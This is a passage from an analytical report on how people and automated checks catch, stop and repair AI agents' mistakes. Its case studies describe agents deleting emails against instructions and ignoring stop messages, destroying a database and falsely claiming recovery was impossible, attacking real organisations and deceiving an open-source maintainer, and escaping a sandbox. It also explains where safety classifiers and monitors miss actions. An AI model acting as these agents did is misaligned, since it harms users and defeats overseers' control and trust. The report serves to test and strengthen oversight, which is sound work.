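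The NTSB also named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and listed the company's failings as contributing factors. Visual Expert, a human factors website, calls this surprising given how much the agency had established about the company. But the NTSB's job is to prevent accidents, and its report states that it does not assign fault or blame.

The other half of Elish's definition, limited control, fits less well. The driver could have braked at any moment, had a clear view and was working under a ban on phones. She probably had the power to act and access to the information she needed, two of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for an effective reviewer. Long, uneventful trips make it hard to keep watching, but streaming a television show is more than a lapse of attention. Elish wrote before the NTSB published its final report, when it was less clear what the driver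 had been looking at.

The driver deserved some of the blame, but only she received a criminal penalty for a death that Uber's decisions had made more likely. If the prompt at the online shop said only "cleaning up test data", the developer would be a clearer example, because they could not have known what they were approving.

### Judging: denials at Cigna

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on internal documents from Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. A system called PxDx checked each claim against a list of the tests and procedures Cigna accepted for the patient's diagnosis. Claims that didn't match went to a company doctor for denial. Doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

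Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds, so Cigna needed doctors to sign its denials. Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors signed them in batches without opening the patients' files. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months. Every month the company sent its doctors a scorecard of how quickly they had cleared PxDx cases.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and it denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also pointed out that these reviews happen after treatment, so they affect who pays and not whether a patient receives care. It did not respond to detailed questions about the numbers.

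If the figures are right, the doctors cannot have judged individual cases. The review times don't show whether the denials were wrong, and the list may have been correct for most of them. ProPublica followed one wrong denial, in which Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test that had confirmed a deficiency. When the patient appealed, a second Cigna doctor spent longer on the case than a batch signature takes, but upheld the denial because the records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test.

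Appeals were the main remaining way to correct a wrong denial, and Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal. If wrongly denied patients appealed at that rate, 95% of wrong denials would stand even if every appeal succeeded. These patients may appeal more often than others, but many will pay a bill of a few hundred dollars to avoid the trouble.

Patients sued Cigna in California, but the litigation has so far established very little about how the doctors worked. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and that Cigna's decisions on the plaintiffs' claims broke the federal law on employee benefits. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025) let only part of the case go ahead. According to Bloomberg Law's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit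 Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025), the judge dismissed the claims that Cigna had wrongly denied benefits because the plaintiffs had not alleged enough facts, but allowed them to try again.

A judge let claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty against Cigna proceed because the company's own rules required a doctor to evaluate whether care was necessary, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). Like the UK rules on automated decisions, these claims are more about whether a person really took part in the decisions than about how many were wrong.

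According to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) that both sides filed in August, the case was set for trial on 30 November 2027, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and witnesses were still giving evidence. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut. Until a court examines the evidence, the account of how the doctors worked rests on leaked documents and former employees, and Cigna disputes it.

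### Acting in time: an email agent at full speed

Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, recognized that her AI agent was making a mistake but could not stop it from where she was. In February 2026 she connected OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer, to her main inbox. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". It deleted more than 200 emails, according to TechBriefly (2026).

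Yue was on her phone, and the agent was running on a computer elsewhere. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots of her ordering it to stop by instant message. The deletions continued, and she ran to the computer "like I was defusing a bomb". IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes a later message in which she told the agent that it had stopped only when she killed all the processes on the machine. The agent's output included an apology and a promise that it would not happen again, but such text does not change the next run unless someone changes the software or its instructions.

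Yue could control the agent remotely only by sending it a message, so stopping it depended on the agent obeying. It was already disregarding one instruction, so it was unlikely to follow another. This is why the Singapore AI Safety Institute asks for stop mechanisms that the agent cannot interfere with. An example would have been a button on the phone that cut off the agent's access to the mailbox.

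The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue suspected that her real inbox was large enough to trigger context compaction, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Language models can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long session the software condenses earlier text, and an instruction can be lost. If that is what happened, more weeks with the small inbox would not have exposed the problem, because nothing had to be condensed. Yue had also deleted the instructions she could find that told the agent to be proactive, but did not know whether she had missed one.

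All of these reports come from Yue's own posts and screenshots. They are good evidence that her messages failed to stop the agent, but weaker evidence of why, since no outside investigator examined the computer.

### Repairing: the agent that ruled out a recovery

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was nine days into building an app with a coding agent from Replit when the agent deleted the app's live database. In posts that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that the agent had told him a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, was impossible because every version was gone. He then reported that "the rollback did work".

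Accounts differ on how the data were recovered. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered them manually. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a post on a University of Alicante blog, quotes an interview with Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, according to which Replit recovered them. Both accounts agree that the data were recoverable and that the agent's statement was false.

Lemkin suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or not known what recovery options existed. The difference hardly matters for repair, because either way the user gets a confident message that there is no point in trying. According to NDTV, Masad said afterwards that Replit keeps backups and can restore them with one click. In the formula for correction capacity, r, the share of noticed mistakes that someone repairs, could have been close to 1, but it would have been zero for a user who believed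 the agent. The delay could also have made the loss permanent at a company like the online shop, which keeps its backups for only seven days.

People naturally ask the agent about the damage because it is already open on the screen and has just worked with the database, but its answer is not an independent check. The shop could avoid depending on that answer by writing down how to restore the database and practising on a copy before anything goes wrong.

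Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced that Replit would automatically separate development and production databases, improve rollback and add a planning-only mode for the agent. Separate databases should prevent more harm than the other two changes because they don't rely on anyone noticing a mistake. The company's promises, made in the days after a public embarrassment, are not evidence that the changes worked.

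### A reviewer who refused

The best-documented success comes from a report by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) on its own failure. AISI tests what advanced models can do, including whether criminals could use them for cyberattacks. In July 2026 it carried out 122 runs with seven models on simulated networks, with internet access and without the developers' misuse filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of those runs went beyond the test and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

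In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and to deceive the maintainer who had to approve it. The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused it. AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

The maintainer was in a much stronger position than most people who face an approval prompt. The code could not enter the project without approval, so a refusal kept it out. The proposal came from a stranger, not from a tool that the maintainer had set up and wanted to see finish. The maintainer could also examine the code instead of relying on the agent's description.

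AISI's own oversight did much worse. Nobody was watching the agents as they worked. The activity began on 25 July, and the institute learned of it on 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff then shut down every run within an hour. Someone who had no part in the test caught the most serious action, which AISI's reviewers had missed. An organisation that measures how well it can correct an agent's mistakes should therefore count the mistakes its own reviewers catch separately from those outsiders catch, because outsiders have no duty to help and may not be there next time.

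AISI describes the margin between success and failure as narrow in several cases, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". It is tightening limits on internet access and introducing monitoring that can block actions during a run.

This incident report is unusual in giving the total number of runs, but its figure of ten in 122 is not a rate for agents in ordinary use. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond its limits, though similar behaviour occurred in runs with correct instructions. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or when the agent understood that its actions were real.

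### Why cases can't supply a rate

A single case can prove that a safeguard can fail in a particular way. Yue's experience shows that designers can't assume an agent will stop when a message tells it to. Cases also suggest tests that are easy to run. For example, the shop could start a harmless long task and try to stop it from a phone, or ask the agent whether a deleted copy is recoverable and then try to recover it.

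Even a large collection of cases is almost no use for estimating how often safeguards fail. Suppose the reviewers at one company let through 10 of 1,000 dangerous actions, and those at another let through 10 of 12. Their catch rates are 99% and 17%, but a journalist who learned of every failure would find ten at each company. Calculating the rates also requires the number of dangerous actions that reviewers stopped, which companies have little reason to publish or even count.

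The failures that become public are also unusual. Yue's story spread because her job is to make AI do what people intend; an accountant who lost 200 emails would have been very unlikely to make the news. Mistakes that nobody noticed are not reported at all, so published cases probably overrepresent sudden, visible damage relative to defects that are hard to notice.

People who know how an event ended also tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Anyone who has read about the shop's deletion knows the command is wrong before looking at it, but the developer sees it as one of many commands in a long afternoon.

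The NTSB guarded against this by working out what the driver could have seen at each moment. It acknowledged that even an attentive driver might not have spotted Herzberg when the system first did, because drivers on a curve don't usually look beyond their own lane. A company investigating a bad approval could also show the same prompt, mixed in with the same harmless ones, to developers who don't know what happened. If most of them approve it too, disciplining the developer who originally approved it will do little to prevent the next mistake.

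## Tests of automated checks, stopping and undoing

While her agent was deleting her email, Summer Yue found out that she could not stop it with a message. If she had tried this on a harmless task first, she would have found out without losing any email. Organisations can test automated checks, stop controls and backups in this way before they need them. Automated checks are especially convenient to test, because a researcher can run the same thousand actions through a check under different conditions without fatigue affecting its results.

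### How a classifier screens an agent's actions

The automated check in Claude Code's auto mode is among the best documented. Anthropic explains that the check skips actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files. It also skips edits to files inside the project folder, because people can review those later in the version history. Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and starting further agents, goes to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to allow or block each action.

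The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a yes-or-no answer without reasoning and is instructed to err towards blocking. If it flags the action, the second stage looks at the same material and reasons before it answers. In Anthropic's tests, the first stage alone had a false-alarm rate of 8.5% and missed 6.6% of the actions in which a real agent had overstepped its instructions. With both stages, false alarms fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%.

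Suppose 10 of an agent's 10,000 actions are mistakes. At these rates, the first stage alone would catch about nine of them and interrupt about 850 acceptable actions. Both stages together would catch about eight and interrupt 40. Using both stages is better for most work, because it avoids 810 interruptions and misses only one more mistake, but not if a single missed mistake could destroy a company's only copy of its data.

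The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve a command. It also removes the results of earlier commands, because an attacker may have planted instructions in a web page or file. When Anthropic included both, the classifier did worse on the set of real oversteps. It missed the fewest oversteps when it received only the commands, but then it also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

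Because the classifier does not receive the results of the agent's actions, it cannot check whether an agent that cancels a job by its number looked the number up or invented it. At the online shop, the classifier would receive the request to clean up test data and the command to delete every account without an order, but not the handful of test accounts from which the agent derived its rule. It might still block the command, since Anthropic instructs it not to treat a vague request to clean up as permission for a mass deletion, but it would have no information showing that most of the accounts belong to customers. Anthropic has since given the classifier a few facts from other sources, such as a list of the changes at risk before a command that could discard unsaved work.

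When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the refusal, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or ends the run if there is no user to ask.

The retries also matter for measuring misses. If an agent tried three versions of the same bad deletion, and the classifier missed each with an independent probability of 17%, the chance that at least one got through would be 43%. The true figure is probably lower, because the classifier is likely to treat similar commands alike and the agent often changes its approach. Still, a test should follow the run to its end and check the files, because a later attempt can do the damage even if the classifier correctly blocks the first.

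Counting blocks can't replace such a test. The payroll company Gusto found a block in about 10% of its sessions, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the check is useful. But some of those blocks may have been false alarms, a weakness the count shares with override rates.

Anthropic's work with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, was better designed. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic used the successful ones to strengthen the classifier. Apollo then retested it on other attacks Anthropic had never had access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Retesting only on the original attacks could not have shown whether the classifier had improved more generally or had just learned to recognise those attacks.

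### Why an outside test found far more misses

Ji and colleagues tested auto mode with AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests for routine operations work, such as cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old files. Each request makes the user's aim clear but leaves something open, such as which files the agent may delete. The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised (95% confidence interval 74% to 87%).

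Some of these actions never reached the classifier, because 36.8% of all the changes were edits to files inside the project folder. When the agent lacked the usual command for deleting old files, it often edited the project's own records instead, with the same effect. Testing only the classifier would not have revealed this gap, which matters less where a version history makes the edit easy to reverse. The gap was still there in October 2026, when *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a study of approval methods for coding agents, tested a newer version of Claude Code.

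The classifier also did badly on the 160 actions it did judge. It blocked 29.7% of the unauthorised actions and 31.9% of the others, so its ability to tell them apart was roughly zero.

| | Anthropic's test | AmPermBench |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the mistaken actions | 52 actions from employees' real sessions | An agent's attempts at deliberately ambiguous requests |
| Why they count as mistakes | An employee refused the action, or someone flagged it later | The action went beyond a defined set of permitted targets |
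| Source of the acceptable actions | 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents | Permitted changes in the same ambiguous tasks |
| Miss rate | 17% | 70% of actions the classifier judged, 81% overall |
| False-alarm rate | 0.4% | 32% of actions the classifier judged |

Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to the workload and do not think the two results conflict. Comparing the workloads supports this explanation. Somebody had noticed every mistake in Anthropic's data, so those mistakes were probably more conspicuous than average. Anthropic's acceptable actions were mostly routine and easy to approve, whereas in AmPermBench a permitted deletion looks much like a forbidden one. Neither figure is the miss rate for ordinary use, which depends on how often users give ambiguous instructions.

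Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a further reason in a follow-up study, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They ran the same 128 requests through newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, a coding agent from the Chinese company Alibaba. The three products' checks let through between 54% and 93% of the actions that went too far. But 132 of those 143 actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had looked up. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files within a range of ticket numbers. The agent deleted a colleague's files as well as the user's, and the rule against this appeared only in the benchmark's answer key.

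The researchers then added one sentence to each request to specify whose files, which project and which part of the system the agent could touch. They reran the checks on the same recorded actions.

| Product | Misses, original request | Misses, rule stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
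| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Misses and false alarms both fell, so the checks had become better at telling good actions from bad ones, not just stricter. The sentence helped the agents even more. When they repeated all 128 tasks with the rule in the request, none of the three proposed an action that broke it. With the original requests, between 13 and 54 of the 128 tasks had ended with an unauthorised change, depending on the product.

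When measuring correction capacity, it is fair to count an action as a miss even if the check had no access to the rule, because the colleague loses the files either way. Counting it would be unfair when judging a model's ability. The distinction matters for the remedy, since a more capable model won't supply a rule that nobody has written down.

Writing rules down is harder in practice than in the experiment. Yang and colleagues took their sentences from the answer key, so the rules were complete and correct. The experiment did not include partial or mistaken rules. The developer at the shop could easily have written "delete only test accounts", but that would not have helped an agent that already believed it was deleting only test accounts. A useful rule would have included a way to recognise a test account.

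Small choices in the set-up can also change what a test measures. When Yang and colleagues replaced Claude Code's checking model with the stronger Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24. But the new model refused to answer all 197 second-stage questions, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 acceptable actions, false alarms rose from 23 to 134, which a test that counted only misses would not have shown.

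*Ajar* (2026), a comparison of defences for agents, tested whether Claude Code's auto mode would allow particular actions. To make Claude Code propose those actions, the researchers put an instruction in the system prompt, the standing text that a developer gives a model. When they put the instruction in the user's message instead, auto mode allowed every action, presumably because it treated the message as the user's permission. Someone who tests a check by typing in dangerous requests may therefore learn only that it allows what the user asks for.

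### When one language model checks another

A second AI check adds little if it fails on the same actions as the first, as the two judges in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* often did. Experiments by Yang and colleagues suggest that one reason models share errors is that requests leave out the rules. Nine models, in ten configurations, judged the same 227 actions under identical conditions. Miss rates ranged from 29% to 87%, and the configuration that best separated good actions from bad still missed 29% and wrongly blocked 30%. When the requests stated the rules, misses fell in all ten configurations.

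The models came from several companies, but their inputs all lacked the same fact. Another model given the same input would probably miss many of the same actions. The evidence for this is indirect, because average miss rates do not show how often two models miss the same action. Measuring that requires comparing the models' verdicts on each action, as *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* did.

Giving the models the results of earlier commands reduced misses only when they also had the rules. With the rules, the overall miss rate fell from 9% to 2%; without them, it changed from 58% to 62%. The effect was largest for cancelled jobs, where misses fell from 60% to 4%. The command to cancel a job contains only a number, and the owner's name appears in an earlier result. That name is useful only if the check also includes the rule that the user may cancel only their own jobs.

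Anthropic protects its classifier from planted instructions by withholding results from it, but the classifier then misses this kind of information. Ordinary software could instead look up a particular fact and pass on only that. At the shop, the number of matching accounts would be enough, and a number cannot contain an attacker's instructions.

A check can also recognise that an action is poorly authorised and still approve it. Codex's checking model rates each action on how clearly the user authorised it and how much damage it could do. In one run with the rules stated, it rated 30 forbidden actions low for authorisation and medium for risk, then approved 16 of them. The reasons it gave were mostly that the action was small or reversible. The remedy here is a firmer rule about what a low authorisation rating should lead to, rather than a better model.

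### Evidence that no agent acted on

The 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied show the same weakness over whole tasks. In about 60 of them, the record contained evidence that contradicted the error, but no agent acted on it. No response in any run removed the faulty state.

There was usually plenty of time to catch the error. It typically occurred less than a fifth of the way through the run, and the failure typically became visible two thirds of the run's length later. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Two of the screens it received along the way showed evidence of its mistake.

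Returning the agent to an earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or a standing policy, so the restored agent would have made the same mistake again. At the shop, a restored database is safe only until the agent next cleans up test data, unless somebody also corrects the agent's rule for recognising test data.

Anthropic's Claude, the language model that annotated these runs, had information that each one had failed, so something like hindsight bias may have inflated the number of runs recorded as containing evidence against the error. A model may also miss errors that models tend to make, which would distort the figures in the other direction. Claude rated its confidence as high for only 38 of the records. The researchers compared its annotations with human labels for 88 runs, but those labels identified the decisive step and do not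 test whether agents ignored evidence.

The researchers also searched the raw text of a larger set of runs, a check that doesn't depend on Claude's judgment. The set included 58 runs of one hand-built system. In 26 of those, a content filter had shut down the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software had then issued a final answer that no agent had written, so a user would have received what looked like finished work.

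### Whether agents can repair mistakes

All of these runs had failed, so they cannot show how often repair succeeds. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) set out to measure that rate. The researchers collected 4,568 attempts by ten models at simulated tasks in telephone and bank customer service, personal apps, and series of scripted requests. A program flagged each change the agents made that differed from a reference solution. After further screening, the researchers kept 129 mistakes and saved a checkpoint for each, which is a copy of the records and conversation right after the mistake.

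The agents had made the mistakes themselves, and many were silent defects. For example, when an agent turned on roaming for the wrong phone line, the system reported success. Twelve models then continued from the checkpoints, so that different models faced the same mistake in the same circumstances. Each model was tested with four levels of help, which gave 5,760 continuations in total.

A recovery counted as complete only if the agent corrected the error, damaged nothing else and finished the task. In customer service it also had to follow the company's policy, make no false claims and tell the customer about the mistake.

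| Help the agent received | GPT-6.1-sol corrected the error | GPT-6.1-sol recovered completely | All models corrected the error | All models recovered completely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| A notice that an earlier action was wrong | 21% | 15% | 2% | 2% |
| Which action was wrong | 27% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| What the action changed and how to repair it | 43% | 27% | 11% | 5% |

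GPT-6.1-sol, from OpenAI, did far better than the other eleven. Telling the others that something had gone wrong, or even pointing them to the exact action, barely helped. A monitoring system that alerts the agent may therefore do very little unless the alert includes repair instructions. If only the agent looks for mistakes, the 21% in the table's first row corresponds to d × r in the formula for correction capacity, the share of mistakes that the agent both notices and repairs after they take effect.

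### Why finishing, fixing and telling need separate scores

A benchmark that records only whether the agent finished its task can count an unrepaired mistake as a success. In the personal-app tasks, 84 continuations passed the original test, but 40 of them left the error in place. In some, the agent had paid a bill twice and never recovered the second payment. The customer might not find the duplicate until the end of the month.

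Fixing the error doesn't ensure that the agent finishes the work either. In customer service tests, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B corrected 10 of 38 errors when given full repair instructions, but it never gave the customer what they had originally asked for, so it completed no recoveries. GPT-6.1-sol corrected 16 errors and completed 13 recoveries.

An agent may tell the customer about a mistake without correcting it. With repair instructions, gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, acknowledged the mistake in 61% of its customer-service runs and corrected it in none. Without such instructions, GPT-6.1-sol told the customer in 74% of runs, and no other model did so in more than 6%. An honest report is still valuable when the agent repairs nothing, because it lets a person start the repair. If the agent stays silent, the deadline for undoing the damage may pass before anyone acts.

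Dokme and colleagues did not require agents to ask permission before a repair, because they reasoned that a repair only restores what the customer had before. GPT-6.1-sol's complete recoveries also took longer with repair instructions, which told it to ask (a median of 15 steps, against 11 without them). Letting agents make repairs without asking seems right for a phone setting, but it would be a poor rule for the shop, where restoring the whole database would erase a day's orders.

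Some corrections did not last. In the scripted tasks, agents with repair instructions corrected the error at some point in 84 runs, and later undid the correction in 13 of those. When the researchers corrected the error themselves before handing over, agents still undid the correction at least once in 20 of 180 runs. Checking the records only straight after a repair would miss these later reversals.

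### Errors with no way back

Before testing any model, Dokme and colleagues tried to determine whether each of the 129 mistakes could be fixed. They successfully repaired 57 and proved from the simulation's code that, for another 15, no available action could restore the right state. The other 57 remained undecided. A low recovery rate over all 129 therefore reflects both the agents' failures and the limits of their tools.

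In customer service and the scripted tasks, the best model completed 54% of recoveries from mistakes with a known repair when it had instructions. Six of the twelve models completed fewer than 10%. Twelve of the 57 mistakes were never corrected by any model, whatever help it received. This may be another sign that models share weaknesses, or those repairs may simply have been the hardest.

An action can be impossible to reverse because it destroys the only copy of something, because it takes effect outside the system, or because the agent has no tool for the opposite action. The researchers followed 30 of the original scripted runs step by step to find when repair became impossible. They could locate the exact moment in nine runs, and in all nine it was the mistaken action itself. Those mistakes had to be prevented, because even quick detection would have come too late. In 14 other runs,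 repair was still possible at the end, so even a slow reviewer would have had time to step in.

An organisation can sort its agent's tools along the same lines before anything goes wrong. For each action that changes something, someone tries to reverse it on a copy and writes down how. If the attempt fails, the action should require approval or be blocked automatically. The shop would find that an address change is easy to reverse, a deleted account can be restored for seven days, and a sent email can't be taken back.

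Most other repair benchmarks insert a fault instead of using an agent's own mistake. UndoBench withholds the confirmation that normally follows a change, and Hell or High Water makes some of the agent's functions unavailable. Such faults give the agent a sign that something is wrong, so they test how it handles visible problems. CUA-Recovery and GUI-RobustEval start from agents' own mistakes, but they use desktop programs and include no user whom the agent could inform.

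SecondChance has limits too. It uses a selection of mistakes and does not measure how often agents make them. Most of the models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, and the other two both came from OpenAI and did not attempt the personal-app tasks. Agents usually took over from a different model, which may be harder or easier than repairing their own work. Each model had one try per checkpoint and level of help. The gap between GPT-6.1-sol and the rest suggests that these rates could change quickly as models improve, though separate scores will probably still be needed.

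### What one stopping time leaves out

Stopping an agent takes four intervals, and shortening one of them may not reduce the harm much.

| Interval | Begins | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The agent takes its first wrong action | A person or a monitor registers that something is wrong |
| Deciding | A person or a monitor registers it | Someone, or an automatic rule, orders a halt |
| Halting | The order goes out | The agent produces no further actions |
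| Containing | The agent produces no further actions | Nothing that the agent started is still changing anything |

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, a central system can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system, which tracks the models at work across the company's research computers.

According to *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the delay occurs because the software temporarily stores the results of recent permission checks. It checks whether a job still has permission each time the job needs more output from a model, but a stored result can let the job continue for up to 35 seconds after losing permission. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until Control Room is working again.

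The 35 seconds start when someone decides to intervene, but noticing a problem can take far longer than stopping the agent. The UK's AI Security Institute took three days to learn that its test agents were acting against real organisations, and less than an hour to shut them all down. Shutting them down in 35 seconds would have shortened the whole episode by only about 1%.

In September 2026, an OpenAI agent got onto the internet from a training sandbox and ran for two and a half hours before the company stopped it, as Stan reported in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026). According to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, the kill switch failed. The total time doesn't separate how long OpenAI took to notice the agent from how long it took to stop it. OpenAI needed better monitoring if most of the time went on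 noticing, but Control Room addresses the right problem if most of it went on a stop that didn't work.

Monitoring software can shorten the first two intervals by pausing a job without waiting for a person, which cuts the time to decide almost to zero. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's software can do this. But the monitor is itself a model that judges actions, so it has its own catch rate and false-alarm rate, and if it misses the mistake, the halting interval never begins.

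Containing is the interval people most easily forget. The shop's deletion takes a minute. Suppose the developer notices after 10 seconds, orders a halt 5 seconds later, and the model's output stops 35 seconds after that. All 9,200 accounts still disappear, because the database already has the command and can finish it without the model. If the halt also cut the agent's connection to the database and cancelled its commands, the deletion would stop after 50 seconds, with about 7,700 accounts gone. If that halt took effect instantly, 2,300 would be gone.

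Halting the model's output probably achieves most of what OpenAI needs, because an agent exploring a network relies on the model for every step and can do little without it. But a program the agent has already launched may keep running, as may a copy of the agent on a machine the system can't reach. A report of a stopping time should therefore state what has stopped.

### How to score a stop or restore drill

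A drill is a rehearsal of stopping or restoring, with a known problem and a safe copy of the data. For a stop drill, the shop could have an agent rename 10,000 invented accounts one at a time and set it to start renaming the wrong ones at a moment only the tester knows. The tester records all four intervals and counts the wrong changes made in each. The count matters more than the time, because ten seconds of mass deletion may do more harm than an hour of slow editing.

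The tester then waits and checks again. A stop counts as successful only if nothing changes afterwards, including through scheduled jobs, helper agents and background programs. The tester should also score the half-finished state the agent leaves behind, because repair will be slow, even after a quick stop, if nobody can tell which accounts the agent had reached. The drill should use the equipment people would have at the time, such as a phone at the weekend. The tester should also run one round with the stop system itself switched off. Control Room is supposed to halt everything in that situation, but other systems may let everything continue.

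If a model recognises tests, test results become harder to carry over to its behaviour in real use.

For a restore drill, the tester deletes 9,000 invented accounts from a copy of the shop's database, adds a day of later orders, and asks a member of staff to repair the database. Neither the tester nor the agent gives advice, since Replit's agent wrongly told its user that recovery was impossible. The tester has kept a correct version and can compare the repaired database with it record by record.

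| What to score | Invented result |
|---|---|
| Deleted accounts restored correctly | 8,910 of 9,000 |
| Later orders preserved | 120 of 120 |
| People restored to the mailing list and help desk | 0 of 9,000 |
| Customers who would have received a correct explanation | None, because nobody wrote one |
| Time from the request to the last repair | 5 hours |
| Accounts still correct the next morning | 8,910 of 8,910 |

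A manager who looked only at the database would record a success rate of 99%. The other rows show that the staff member forgot the connected systems and the customers. The last row is included because repairs can be reversed later, for instance when a nightly program copies old data over the new. The shop has to decide how much of the total harm each part represents before it can use these results to calculate r, the share of noticed harm that someone repairs. It should also report the separate scores, because one part can fail every time even when the average is good.

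The total should include every drill the shop schedules, including those in which nobody found the password for the backups. Dokme and colleagues likewise divided complete recoveries by all scheduled runs. Leaving out attempts that never started would remove the failures that a drill is meant to find.

A few successful drills are only weak evidence that a safeguard is reliable. After 20 successes in a row, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence, and after five it could be 45%. The drills also need to resemble the emergencies that matter, since restoring one table of invented accounts is little evidence that the staff could rebuild the whole shop. A single failure is much more informative. If the stop button on the phone fails in a drill on a quiet day, the staff know they need another way to stop the agent.

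## Testing reviewers with planted errors during real work

An organisation can test whether its reviewers notice mistakes by planting known errors in their ordinary work and counting how many they catch. A restore drill doesn't test this, because it only shows whether staff can undo a deletion once they know about it. With planted errors, the organisation knows which mistakes there were to catch, as in an experiment, but the reviewers are doing real work with real stakes. Airports have used this method for about 25 years.

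### Fake threats in real baggage

Threat image projection is software that inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the picture of a passenger's bag. According to Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000), US aviation officials hoped it would make screeners more diligent, and it also records their responses. When a screener reports a threat, the software immediately shows whether it was fake. If it was, the screener has to inspect the bag again without the fake image, since the bag could also contain a real weapon.

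In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The software added a fake to 2.9% of bags. The airport also sent people through its checkpoints with real prohibited items in their bags, and screeners caught 79% of those. They caught a larger share of the fakes, so a screener who finds 90% of fakes will probably find fewer than 90% of real threats. But screeners who did well on one test tended to do well on the other, which makes the fakes useful for comparing screeners or tracking them over time.

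Comparing individuals takes many tests. In the early years, a screener had to face about 100 fakes before 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people instead of chance. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 80% if a low score has consequences, such as compulsory retraining. Reaching 80% took 159 fakes per person in the first six months and 324 in the last six. The number increased because average scores had risen and most people were close to the top.

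### Covert tests and what followed them

In a covert test, someone poses as a passenger and tries to get a prohibited item through the whole checkpoint. *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) reported that US investigators succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts. In one case an alarm went off, but the screener who patted the investigator down missed a fake bomb taped to his back.

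The figure came from officials who had seen a secret report by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security. *Discussing the Transportation Security Administration's Efforts to Address Inspector General Findings* (Roth, 2015) is the inspector general's public account. Auditors with no special training ran the tests at eight airports. Equipment and procedures failed as well as people, so the 4% catch rate measures the whole checkpoint rather than the screeners alone.

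The department reassigned the acting head of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints (Schneier, 2015, *TSA Not Detecting Weapons at Security Checkpoints*). The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reports in *Aviation Security* that the TSA gave about 98% of its screeners an eight-hour course on threats and equipment. In 2017 the inspector general tested 20 airports. A source told Kerley and Cook (2017, *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*) that a failure rate of 80% was "in the ballpark". That would be a real improvement on 96%, but the details are classified, and the second set of tests may have been easier.

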